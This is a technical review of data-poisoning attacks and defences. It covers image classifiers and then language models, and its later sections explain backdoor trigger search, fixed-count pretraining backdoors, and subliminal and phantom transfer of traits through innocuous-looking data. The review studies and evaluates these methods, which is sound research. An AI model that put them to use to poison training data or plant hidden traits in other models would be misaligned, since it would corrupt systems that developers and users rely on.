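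The surrogate's training data has a clearer effect. In last-layer fine-tuning, poisons crafted on surrogates trained with none of the victim's pretraining images were about half as successful as poisons crafted on surrogates trained with all of them. An attacker can't assume access to those images when a company pretrains its feature extractor on private data.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained encoders

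All the victim models named in these experiments are convolutional networks, which build features by sliding small filters over neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and, from the first layer, calculates how each patch relates to all the others. The main attacks date from 2018 to 2020, before vision transformers were common in image classification. Published tests of small-budget, clean-label poisons on vision transformers still seem scarce in 2026, and they don't support a general comparison with convolutional networks.

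We can't infer from the results on convolutional networks how well poisons transfer to transformers. Success on networks the attacker did not use ranged from almost nothing on GoogLeNet to more than 70% in MetaPoison, even though those networks differ less from each other than from a transformer. A poison's effect might depend on fine local patterns that a transformer handles differently, or on broader patterns that both kinds of network learn.

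The closest recent evidence on large pretrained encoders comes from CBV, the 2026 backdoor attack on vision-language models. It worked about equally well on four victim models, but it is not a bounded, small-budget attack, and at least one victim's encoder was closely related to the surrogate.

Public encoders may also make transfer between architectures less important. If a victim freezes a well-known encoder and trains only a last layer, an attacker who guesses which encoder it is can download the same weights. In the ResNet-18 test, the success rate was 85% with the exact weights and 10% without them. The attacker's main difficulty would then be identifying the right version of the encoder, since the attack could fail on another version with the same architecture.

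## How the attacks fare under common tests and defences

The papers that introduced the main targeted attacks tested them on different networks, with different perturbation bounds and training recipes, so a higher success rate in one paper may only reflect an easier test. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several of the original experiments, changed their conditions, and then ran the attacks on a common benchmark.

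### Changing the conditions

The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, with fixed pairs of classes and the same pretrained networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with a randomly drawn target, poison class and set of base images, and with one of ten trained copies of the network. A success rate from 100 trials has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

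The reproduced setting for feature collision uses 50 watermarked poisons and fine-tunes every layer of an AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The one for Convex Polytope uses five poisons among 500 images and fine-tunes only the last layer of a ResNet-18. In both settings, the attacker knows the network's weights, and the network has already been trained on clean versions of the same images.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
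|---|---|---|
| Reproduced original setting | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with augmentation and normalisation, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with stochastic gradient descent | 51% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (unchanged) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead | 16% | 100% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |
| Victim with a different architecture | 4% | 16% |
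| The class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% |

Augmentation and normalisation weakened both attacks considerably. Schwarzschild and colleagues also attribute the drop to stochastic gradient descent, but switching to it from Adam hurt only Convex Polytope. Feature collision did slightly better after the switch, though the difference could be due to chance. The 19% for Convex Polytope comes from the paper's main text, but the appendix gives 12%.

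Feature collision depended heavily on the small AlexNet and on large perturbations. It succeeded in 4% of trials on ResNet-18 even when the poisons were crafted on that network, so the 4% in the black-box test is weak evidence about transfer. The CIFAR-100 test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, so the fall from 92% to 16% isn't due to the new data alone. Convex Polytope remained much more effective under a tight perturbation bound and on unfamiliar data, as long as the attacker knew the network.

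Both attacks did slightly worse on the class pairs used in the original papers than on random pairs, so those papers had not picked unusually easy classes. Dataset size mattered more. With 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging the dataset from 500 images (five poisons) to 50,000 (500 poisons) raised feature collision's success rate from 46% to 78% and cut Convex Polytope's from 100% to 26%.

### The benchmark

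The benchmark fixes the perturbation bound at 8/255 and gives every attack the same targets and base images. In the fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, victims pretrained on CIFAR-100 learn a new last layer from 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. The attacker has one ResNet-18, and the black-box victims are a VGG11 and a MobileNet-V2. For training from scratch, the attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 images, and the reported result is the average across all three architectures. On TinyImageNet, the attacker has a VGG16 and 250 poisons, and the from-scratch victim is also a VGG16.

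| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, other architectures | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, other architectures | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

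In this test, Bullseye Polytope keeps its advantage when the attacker knows the feature extractor, and gradient matching still works on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. In 25 from-scratch trials each on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and gradient matching 8, too close to rank them. Gradient matching's 26% success rate on CIFAR-10 is an average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues reported 36% for MobileNet-V2 on the same scenarios, so a rate from 100 trials can easily shift by ten points when someone else runs the test.

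The claim that Convex Polytope outperforms feature collision has weaker support. Zhu and colleagues compared their bounded attack with a version of feature collision that penalised large changes but did not bound them. When both attacks have the same bound, Convex Polytope leads on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisons, by 33% to 22% in the main results and by 24% to 16% in the appendix. Feature collision leads on TinyImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with 100 or more poisons.

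#### More poisons and more surrogates

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied how many of the 2,500 fine-tuning images were poisoned, and let the attacker craft the poisons on several architectures at once.

| Attack | Poisons | Known network | Black-box victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one surrogate | 100 | 59% | 5% |
| Feature collision, several surrogates | 100 | 40% | 33% |
| Feature collision, one surrogate | 250 | 93% | 17% |
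| Feature collision, several surrogates | 250 | 79% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope, several surrogates | 250 | 47% | 37% |

Adding surrogates improved black-box success far more than increasing the poison budget did. It also lowered success on the known network somewhat, as the gradient-alignment argument predicts. However, the paper doesn't list the extra surrogates, so they may have included the black-box victims' architectures. The largest budget, 250 poisons, is also extreme. All the poisons come from one class, and the fine-tuning set has only 250 images per class, so they replace that class entirely.

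An attacker on the open web would struggle to control so much of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the images, a fifth of the smallest share poisoned in the original gradient-matching experiments.

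### Easy and hard targets

Random sampling makes a comparison fair, but targets still differ widely in how easy they are to attack. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images, trying to get each one classified as each of the other nine classes, with eight victim models per attempt. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked on all eight victims in 59% of the 900 combinations, and on three or fewer in 17%.

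They argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones is less of a threat than its average success rate suggests. This is the right measure when the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. But if any error will do, the attacker can choose an easy target, so the defender has to worry about the most vulnerable images.

#### Predicting vulnerability

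Xu and colleagues propose four measures that can be calculated without running an attack. One is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions for an image over every epoch of their 100 clean training runs. Each run has 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per CIFAR-10 image. Attacks produced the intended misclassification in 22% of attempts on a photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.999, and in 90% of attempts on one with an EPA of 0.68. A second measure, the dominant prediction score, uses the label the networks predicted most often instead of the correct label, so a defender can apply it to unlabelled images.

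The other two measures depend on the class that the attacker wants. Poisoning distance is the smallest η for which a single step on the mislabelled target,

θ − η ∇θ ℓ(target, attacker's label; θ),

makes a clean network give the attacker's label. The fourth measure takes the weights after that step and applies the lower bound from Gradient Cancelling to estimate how many poisons would hold a network there. Calculating the distance for all nine wrong labels takes about a second, whereas EPA requires the 100 training runs.

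In the main test, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. Among aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded on 47% of the high-EPA group and 94% of the low-EPA group. With last-layer fine-tuning, the corresponding rates were 50% and 95% for Bullseye Polytope, and 1% and 28% for feature collision. A clean network's final confidence could not replace EPA as a guide to which images were vulnerable. In one comparison, the group with slightly higher confidence but lower EPA was about twice as easy to poison.

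In a test on ten hard targets, raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased the attack success rate only from 64% to 73%.

The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest EPA probably overstates how useful EPA is. Clean networks already misclassify some low-EPA images, sometimes as the class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations for this reason when they tested the class-specific measures, but they do not report doing so for the from-scratch comparison of high and low EPA. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, although it was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope.

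EPA failed on TinyImageNet. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA targets and 25% against low-EPA ones, although low-EPA targets were expected to be easier to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few for stable predictions during training. The class-specific measures did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, where each correctly ordered the easiest and hardest labels for eight of the ten true classes.

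### Filtering the training data

A defender who can't tell which image the attacker is targeting can still look for the poisons. Yang and colleagues' detector caught wrongly labelled digits by their high loss, but clean-label poisons can have low loss, and pGAN's digits passed outlier tests more often than real ones did. Newer filters therefore compare images inside a network:

- Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. A ship whose features resemble a frog's will have frogs for neighbours.
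- EPIC groups images by their gradients during training and drops the isolated ones.
- Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.
- Confusion Training adds randomly mislabelled clean images to the suspect data. These stop the network from fitting ordinary images, so the ones it still fits are suspicious.

SAGE, the 2026 method from Han and colleagues, starts from a few images that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10 these are two clean images per class and two confirmed poisons. The defender compares every other image with these 22, using a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, and computes

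poison score = Σ (over checked poisons) e^(τs) / Σ (over all checked images) e^(τs),

where s is the cosine similarity and τ controls how much the closest matches count. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to the 20 clean images scores 0.83. At 0.7 and 0.6, it scores 0.27. The defender removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

Han and colleagues tested these filters against 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, with 20 trials per attack. The table gives their results at 16/255. Victims fine-tuned their last layer for Bullseye Polytope and trained from scratch for gradient matching. The brackets show how many of the removed images were poisons.

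| Filter | Bullseye success | Accuracy | Removed | Gradient-matching success | Accuracy | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.6% | – | 95% | 94.9% | – |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 93.9% | 363 (176) | 10% | 90.1% | 225 (39) |
| EPIC | 15% | 94.6% | 9,237 (481) | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 (60) |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 92.4% | 1,000 (84) | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 (51) |
| Confusion Training | 70% | 93.3% | – | 15% | 90.5% | – |
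| SAGE | 0% | 93.8% | 832 (496) | 5% | 89.9% | 897 (480) |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons and removed less than 2% of the data. EPIC defended against gradient matching as well as SAGE did, but it discarded 40% of the training set and found only 60 poisons.

In the gradient-matching tests, however, accuracy fell by nearly five points after Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images. Losing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the victim models trained on filtered data may also have been trained differently in some other way. That difference could explain part of the drop in attack success too, since Deep k-NN left about 460 of the 500 poisons in place. A control that removed 225 random images would settle the question, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

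SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons from the attack in progress. If 1% of the images are poisons, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind, and an inspector with that miss rate would have to check about 1,400. SAGE was weaker on TinyImageNet, where it found half of the poisons and cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus, an optimised backdoor, from 91% to 13%, but left that of another, Wicked-Blended, at 46%.

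None of these tests used poisons designed to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, which would weaken them somewhat, or add a penalty for resembling known poisons. In regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that poisons designed in advance to be inconspicuous could make most defences counterproductive, so results against unadapted attacks probably overstate how well defences work.

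### Adversarial training and purification

Instead of searching for poisons, a defender can try to make small perturbations matter less. Adversarial training does this by using the worst perturbation ρ of each image within a radius r. When r is small and limits straight-line distance,

max over ρ of ℓ(x + ρ) ≈ ℓ(x) + r · ‖∇x ℓ(x)‖,

so the victim is in effect penalising its own sensitivity to the pixels. This should make feature collision harder, because an insensitive feature extractor won't move a ship's features close to a frog's within a tight bound.

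The evidence on crafted poisons comes mainly from experiments that added noise to the whole training set. Adversarial training undid most of these attacks, though it lowered accuracy by about ten points. It did not undo robust error-minimising noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training. These experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't establish how often a few hundred poisons could still make a model misclassify one target.

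Granziol tested a closely related method, an input-gradient penalty, against a backdoor. Ordinary augmentation alone did little to stop the backdoor, but it worked well when combined with the penalty. Training five times as long with the penalty raised training accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective. The attacker fixed the trigger in advance and didn't adapt it to the penalty.

Purification changes the images before training, for example by compressing them or passing them through a diffusion model. Both methods weakened many kinds of whole-dataset noise in the studies that Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe. Removing the perturbation from each image is a similar problem for targeted poisons under the same bound, but small remnants across the poisons could still add up if they pushed the weights in the same direction. Purification also removes some detail from clean images, which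 may lower accuracy.

An attacker who knows the purification method could include it in each crafting step, as gradient matching already does with crops and flips. Purification may also do little against the generated base images in guided diffusion poisoning, because part of that attack lies in the image's content, which a diffusion model would treat as normal.

### Certificates from many models

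A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction, so the attacker gains nothing by adapting to the defence. The simplest way to get one is to divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and take a majority vote. Suppose 620 of 1,000 models vote "frog" and 300 vote "ship". If each poison can affect only one model, it can narrow the gap by at most two votes, so 159 poisons cannot change the result.

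Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. If 1% of the training images are poisons, a sample of 100 images contains no poisons about 37% of the time. Smaller samples are more often clean, but models trained on them are less accurate.

Basic bagging certificates assume that a single poison in a model's training sample gives the attacker control of that model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also use the perturbation bound. They add random noise to the sampled images and the test image. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy data has a similar distribution with or without it, which limits how far the vote can move.

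Each MNIST ensemble had 10,000 models, and each CIFAR-10 ensemble had 1,000. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. On a two-digit version of MNIST, it stayed above 45% against clean-label backdoors with 2% of the training data poisoned. An older method that adds noise without sampling couldn't certify any images once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. But if the two digits were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because poison couldn't change its output.

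The limits on the perturbation are also tight. Rose and Oprea measure it by straight-line distance and use a limit of 1 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in their backdoor tests. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 allows an average change of about 2.3/255 across a CIFAR-10 image, far less than the usual 8/255. On MNIST, raising the limit from 1 to 2 removed nearly all the benefit of adding noise over sampling alone. Noise also lowered the ensemble's accuracy on unpoisoned data.

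### Certificates that bound training

Another approach leaves the victim's training unchanged and calculates every set of weights that training could reach. For example, suppose the one-weight model starts at 1 and trains on the poison (2, −1), but the attacker can change the poison's x to any value from 1.9 to 2.1. After one update with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight must lie between 0.349 and 0.449. After two, it must lie between −0.015 and 0.097.

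A simple method computes separate ranges for the weight and the gradient at each update. To find the lowest weight after the second update, it subtracts the largest possible gradient from the smallest possible weight, although the gradient is largest only when the weight is largest too. It does the reverse for the highest weight, which gives a range of −0.059 to 0.133. The weight is still guaranteed to fall within this range, but the range is already 1.7 times as wide as it needs to be and can become too wide to be useful over thousands of updates.

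*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes all the training updates and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which the gradient in each update must match the weights and poison that produced it. A solver searches for the most damaging poisons while proving an upper limit on the damage. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the defender has both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate.

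The method doesn't reduce accuracy, but it works only at a very small scale. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 points. On a set of 100 points in two dimensions, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With more changes, it still gave valid but looser limits. Earlier methods that carry ranges forward run on larger models, but they certified an accuracy of 0% on these small problems.

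Each certificate also covers only one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so a victim who retrains with a new random seed needs a new certificate.

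## Poisons for language models and their transfer between model families

An attacker who poisons an image can use the gradient to change a pixel by as little as 1/255. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change it slightly, so the usual bound on the size of a perturbation has no direct counterpart in text.

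A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. An attacker can use this gradient to rank possible replacement tokens, or to optimise blends of tokens and convert them into real tokens at the end. The attacker can also have another language model write the poisons.

### Ranking replacement tokens

If a token has the embedding e and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss at e, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by about

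g · (e′ − e).

Suppose the current token's embedding e is (0, 0) and the gradient g of the loss with respect to it is (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (−0.5, 0.5) should lower the loss by 1.5, while replacing it with one at (0.2, 0.6) should lower it by only 0.2. A single gradient computation can rank the whole vocabulary this way. The estimate is rough because token embeddings lie far apart, so the attacker runs the model on the best candidates and keeps the one that works best.

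*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a gradient-based search for backdoor triggers. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. The attacker searches for a trigger that makes the model more likely to give a chosen answer when added to the end of many different inputs, then adds the trigger to 40 training examples, about 1% of the data. The search requires losses and gradients from the victim model. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so the gradients don't account for how training on the poisons will change the model.

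The table compares these learned triggers with the fixed, meaningless string "cf". It shows how much accuracy fell on inputs containing the trigger, as a percentage of the unpoisoned model's accuracy. The attacker wanted the model to label every film review positive, which would cut accuracy by about half.

| Victim | Film reviews, "cf" | Film reviews, learned | Sorting requests by topic, "cf" | Sorting requests by topic, learned |
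|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.3% | 40.7% | 57.9% | 82.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 39.8% | 47.2% | 55.7% | 81.3% |
| Flan-T5-3B | −1.2% | 47.6% | 2.9% | 65.7% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.0% | 54.6% | 0.2% | 76.0% |

The fixed string had almost no effect on the Flan-T5 models, but on film reviews it worked better than the learned trigger against LLaMA2-7B. The attacker chose the learned triggers to push the model towards the wrong answer before it trained on any poisons, so they might have caused some of the errors in a clean model too.

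Qiang and colleagues report that their triggers transfer to other models in the same family. They don't claim transfer between families.

### Gradient matching for pretraining text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted gradient matching to pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The attacker is a dataset owner who wants to know whether someone has trained a model on the data. The owner makes up a secret prompt and a secret response from random tokens, keeps the pair out of the training data, and crafts poisons whose gradient points in the same direction as the pair's.

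The owner makes the text adjustable by first assigning a probability to every vocabulary token at each position in the poison. The surrogate receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, so its input can change smoothly. Random noise during the optimisation makes each average resemble the embedding of a single token. After 200 steps, the owner draws real tokens from the final probabilities.

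The victim models had 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Poisons made up less than 0.005% of those tokens and did not noticeably lower the models' benchmark scores. To test for the secret, the owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's most likely next tokens. On the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability that a clean model would do as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A probability that low means most of the 20 secret tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices.

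The transfer test used four secrets with one-token responses. When the victim had 135 million weights, the probability of the result arising by chance was 8 × 10⁻⁴ for poisons crafted on a surrogate of the same size, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a 360-million-weight surrogate, and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for a 1.4-billion-weight one. These large differences correspond to only one, two and three successes out of four, so they are weak evidence that larger surrogates make better poisons.

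All these models followed a similar design and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A different tokenizer would split the poisons differently, and Bouaziz and colleagues warn that the poisons may not transfer in that case. The experiments therefore show transfer between models of different sizes but not between model families. The poisons are also mostly gibberish, and a standard text-quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

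### When fixed text is enough

Putting the secret pair directly into the training data worked better than gradient matching. The owner needed gradients only to keep the secret out of the data. An attacker who doesn't mind including the desired behaviour in the data can often write the poisons by hand.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

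Any model that learns from the text can learn the association, so poisons like these don't depend on a surrogate. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning one task in instruction tuning, ten poisoned examples could make models from several families insert a chosen name, year or place. When each example repeated a fixed string five times, success averaged between 50% and 65%, depending on the kind of string. Using the string once per example was about half as effective.

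Gradients can still help to explain which handwritten poisons work best. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) considers a simple model that scores a text by adding up a weight for each word. If a text carries the label "positive", has a score of s and contains the trigger phrase n times, the gradient for the phrase's weight is

−n / (1 + eˢ).

A text that mentions the phrase three times and has a score of −2 gives a gradient of about −2.6, while a text that mentions it once and has a score of 2 gives −0.12. The best poisons therefore repeat the phrase in texts that the model misclassifies as negative. An attacker can find such texts from a model's outputs alone.

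These results concern simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or a particular word. They don't show that handwritten poisons would be enough to teach a complicated behaviour, or one that the attacker must keep out of the training data.

### Training a language model to write the data

Using a generator avoids the problem of optimising individual tokens. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases would change another model in a chosen way. They used the metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues, but differentiated with respect to each text's weight in the training loss, which is continuous even though the text isn't. Each derivative estimates how much increasing that text's weight would help produce the chosen change, and serves as the generator's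 reward.

In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to produce about 98,000 paraphrases as training data for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training on them changed a square of 441 weights in GPT-2's output layer so that the directions of the changes formed a working QR code. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost. In a smaller version, where the changes formed the number 67, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary encyclopedia text.

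The generator worked when Thrush and colleagues computed the rewards using Adam, but failed when they used plain stochastic gradient descent. With a single step of stochastic gradient descent, the reward reduces to a dot product between the text's gradient and the target's, similar to the quantity used in gradient matching.

The attacker in these experiments supplies all the training text and knows the target model's weights. The only test on another model trained Llama 3.2 Base on data made for Llama 3.2 Instruct, a close relative. That test measured ability in another language, and the generator had learned to write in that language, which would help almost any model. The experiments therefore don't show whether finely tuned changes transfer between families.

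### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pass a trait to another model without anyone optimising the text. They told one model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only plain numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model (the student) on them. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits, and a teacher with generally harmful behaviour passed some of it on.

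They also proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started with the same weights. The main idea fits in a few lines. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ and the student's θ₀, with Δ small, and let J be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

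η Jᵀ J Δ,

and the dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

The same data can have opposite effects on students with different starting weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, answers a number prompt with the product ab, and gives owls a score of a. The teacher starts at (1, 1), and raising its a to 1.1 changes its answer to the number prompt from 1 to 1.1. If a student also starts at (1, 1), one training step on this answer with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its a to 1.01, so its owl score goes up. A student that starts at (−1, −1) also answers 1 at first, but the same training step moves its a to −1.01, so its owl score goes down.

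This suggests that transfer between families should be poor, since the same data produces similar gradients in two copies of a model but may not in unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out either.

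#### Later tests with different starting weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this directly on small models whose training histories they could compare. For each pairing, they trained many students on numbers the teacher generated and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among the students counted.

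| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

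Even the lowest share is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. But transfer between different models was rare and usually slight. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, as with some of MetaPoison's image poisons. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining.

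One experiment replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared as often as the originals but in no meaningful order. In Pythia, the random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect on students based on the teacher's own model. In OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%. A change in how often certain numbers appear is a simple pattern that different models could learn, but this experiment doesn't show that this pattern causes transfer between them.

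*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that favored cats, students based on the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, though smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.

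A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that makes the model express a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns such a vector because it helps to predict the teacher's text. In tests on ten traits, a model's own vector most reliably helped to predict text from that same model. Part of each vector therefore seems to be specific to the model, which would be one explanation for the weak transfer between families.

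### Phantom Transfer

Number sequences can carry little meaning that different models could share. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000. The teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, was told to answer concisely while feeling positive about one of four topics: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed answers that referred to the topic and fine-tuned student models on the rest.

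To measure the effect, they asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how many answers named the topic. A broader measure also counted three related answers, such as "Christianity" for Catholicism. The control students were trained on concise answers from a teacher without the favourable prompt.

The attack worked in nearly all combinations of teacher, topic and student, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as students. For example, with Gemma-3 as the teacher and a random tenth of the data removed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time, Reagan 80%, Stalin 33% and the United Kingdom 50%. Rates for the controls stayed near zero. As a teacher, GPT-4.1 didn't produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because it resisted the role.

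Draganov and colleagues later added three students, all trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B. The controls never named either topic.

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The results varied widely. If transfer depended on shared starting weights, the student from the teacher's own product line should have been the most affected, but the Reagan data affected it least. With 50 questions per measurement, each rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, which is too small to explain the largest differences.

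#### Do overt references carry the effect?

An earlier post from the same project, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, drew the objection that the data still contained recognisable hints. For example, its pro-Stalin answers often used the phrase "forging ahead", and one pro-British metaphor compared winter to a tweed cloak. A commenter argued that the student models were making a subtle but understandable generalisation from such hints, and that "subliminal learning" should mean only the effect that depends on a particular model.

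Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the experiment and 1,000 answers from each dataset, leaving out the most obvious examples. It identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. Some datasets contained recognisable clues, but the two topics it missed had also transferred. The students' mistakes also suggest that meaning matters, since some came to prefer Lenin to Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy to Catholicism.

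The post acknowledges that its attack isn't strictly subliminal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues argue that overt references can't be the only source of the effect, because none of the data-level defences they tested consistently stopped it. They also produced openly favourable answers by adding a steering vector to the teacher's activations. In most cases, students trained on these answers named the topic or a related one less than 20% of the time, so open praise isn't enough by itself. But steering may have changed the text in other ways, and the comparison doesn't identify what transmits the effect.

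They tentatively suggest that models learn similar associations during pretraining between topics and certain wording or ways of framing a subject. The attack worked better with open-ended instructions, such as requests for stories, which give the teacher more freedom to express those associations. With 5,000 poisons, highly open-ended instructions made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

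If this explanation is right, numbers mostly carry patterns that depend on a model's own weights, while ordinary text can carry associations that many models share. Phantom Transfer then doesn't contradict Cloud and colleagues' theorem. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites another 2026 study, by Shah and colleagues, which also found weaker transfer between models through numbers than through natural language.

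#### The share of poisons

Phantom Transfer needs far more poison than a simple backdoor. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisons rather than their number. 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

This differs from the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, probably because the attacks have different aims. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. A general preference affects answers without any trigger, and clean examples can pull those answers back towards normal. An attacker who wants to instil such a preference would therefore need to supply much of the fine-tuning data, which is more plausible for a company selling synthetic datasets than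 for someone posting a few pages online.
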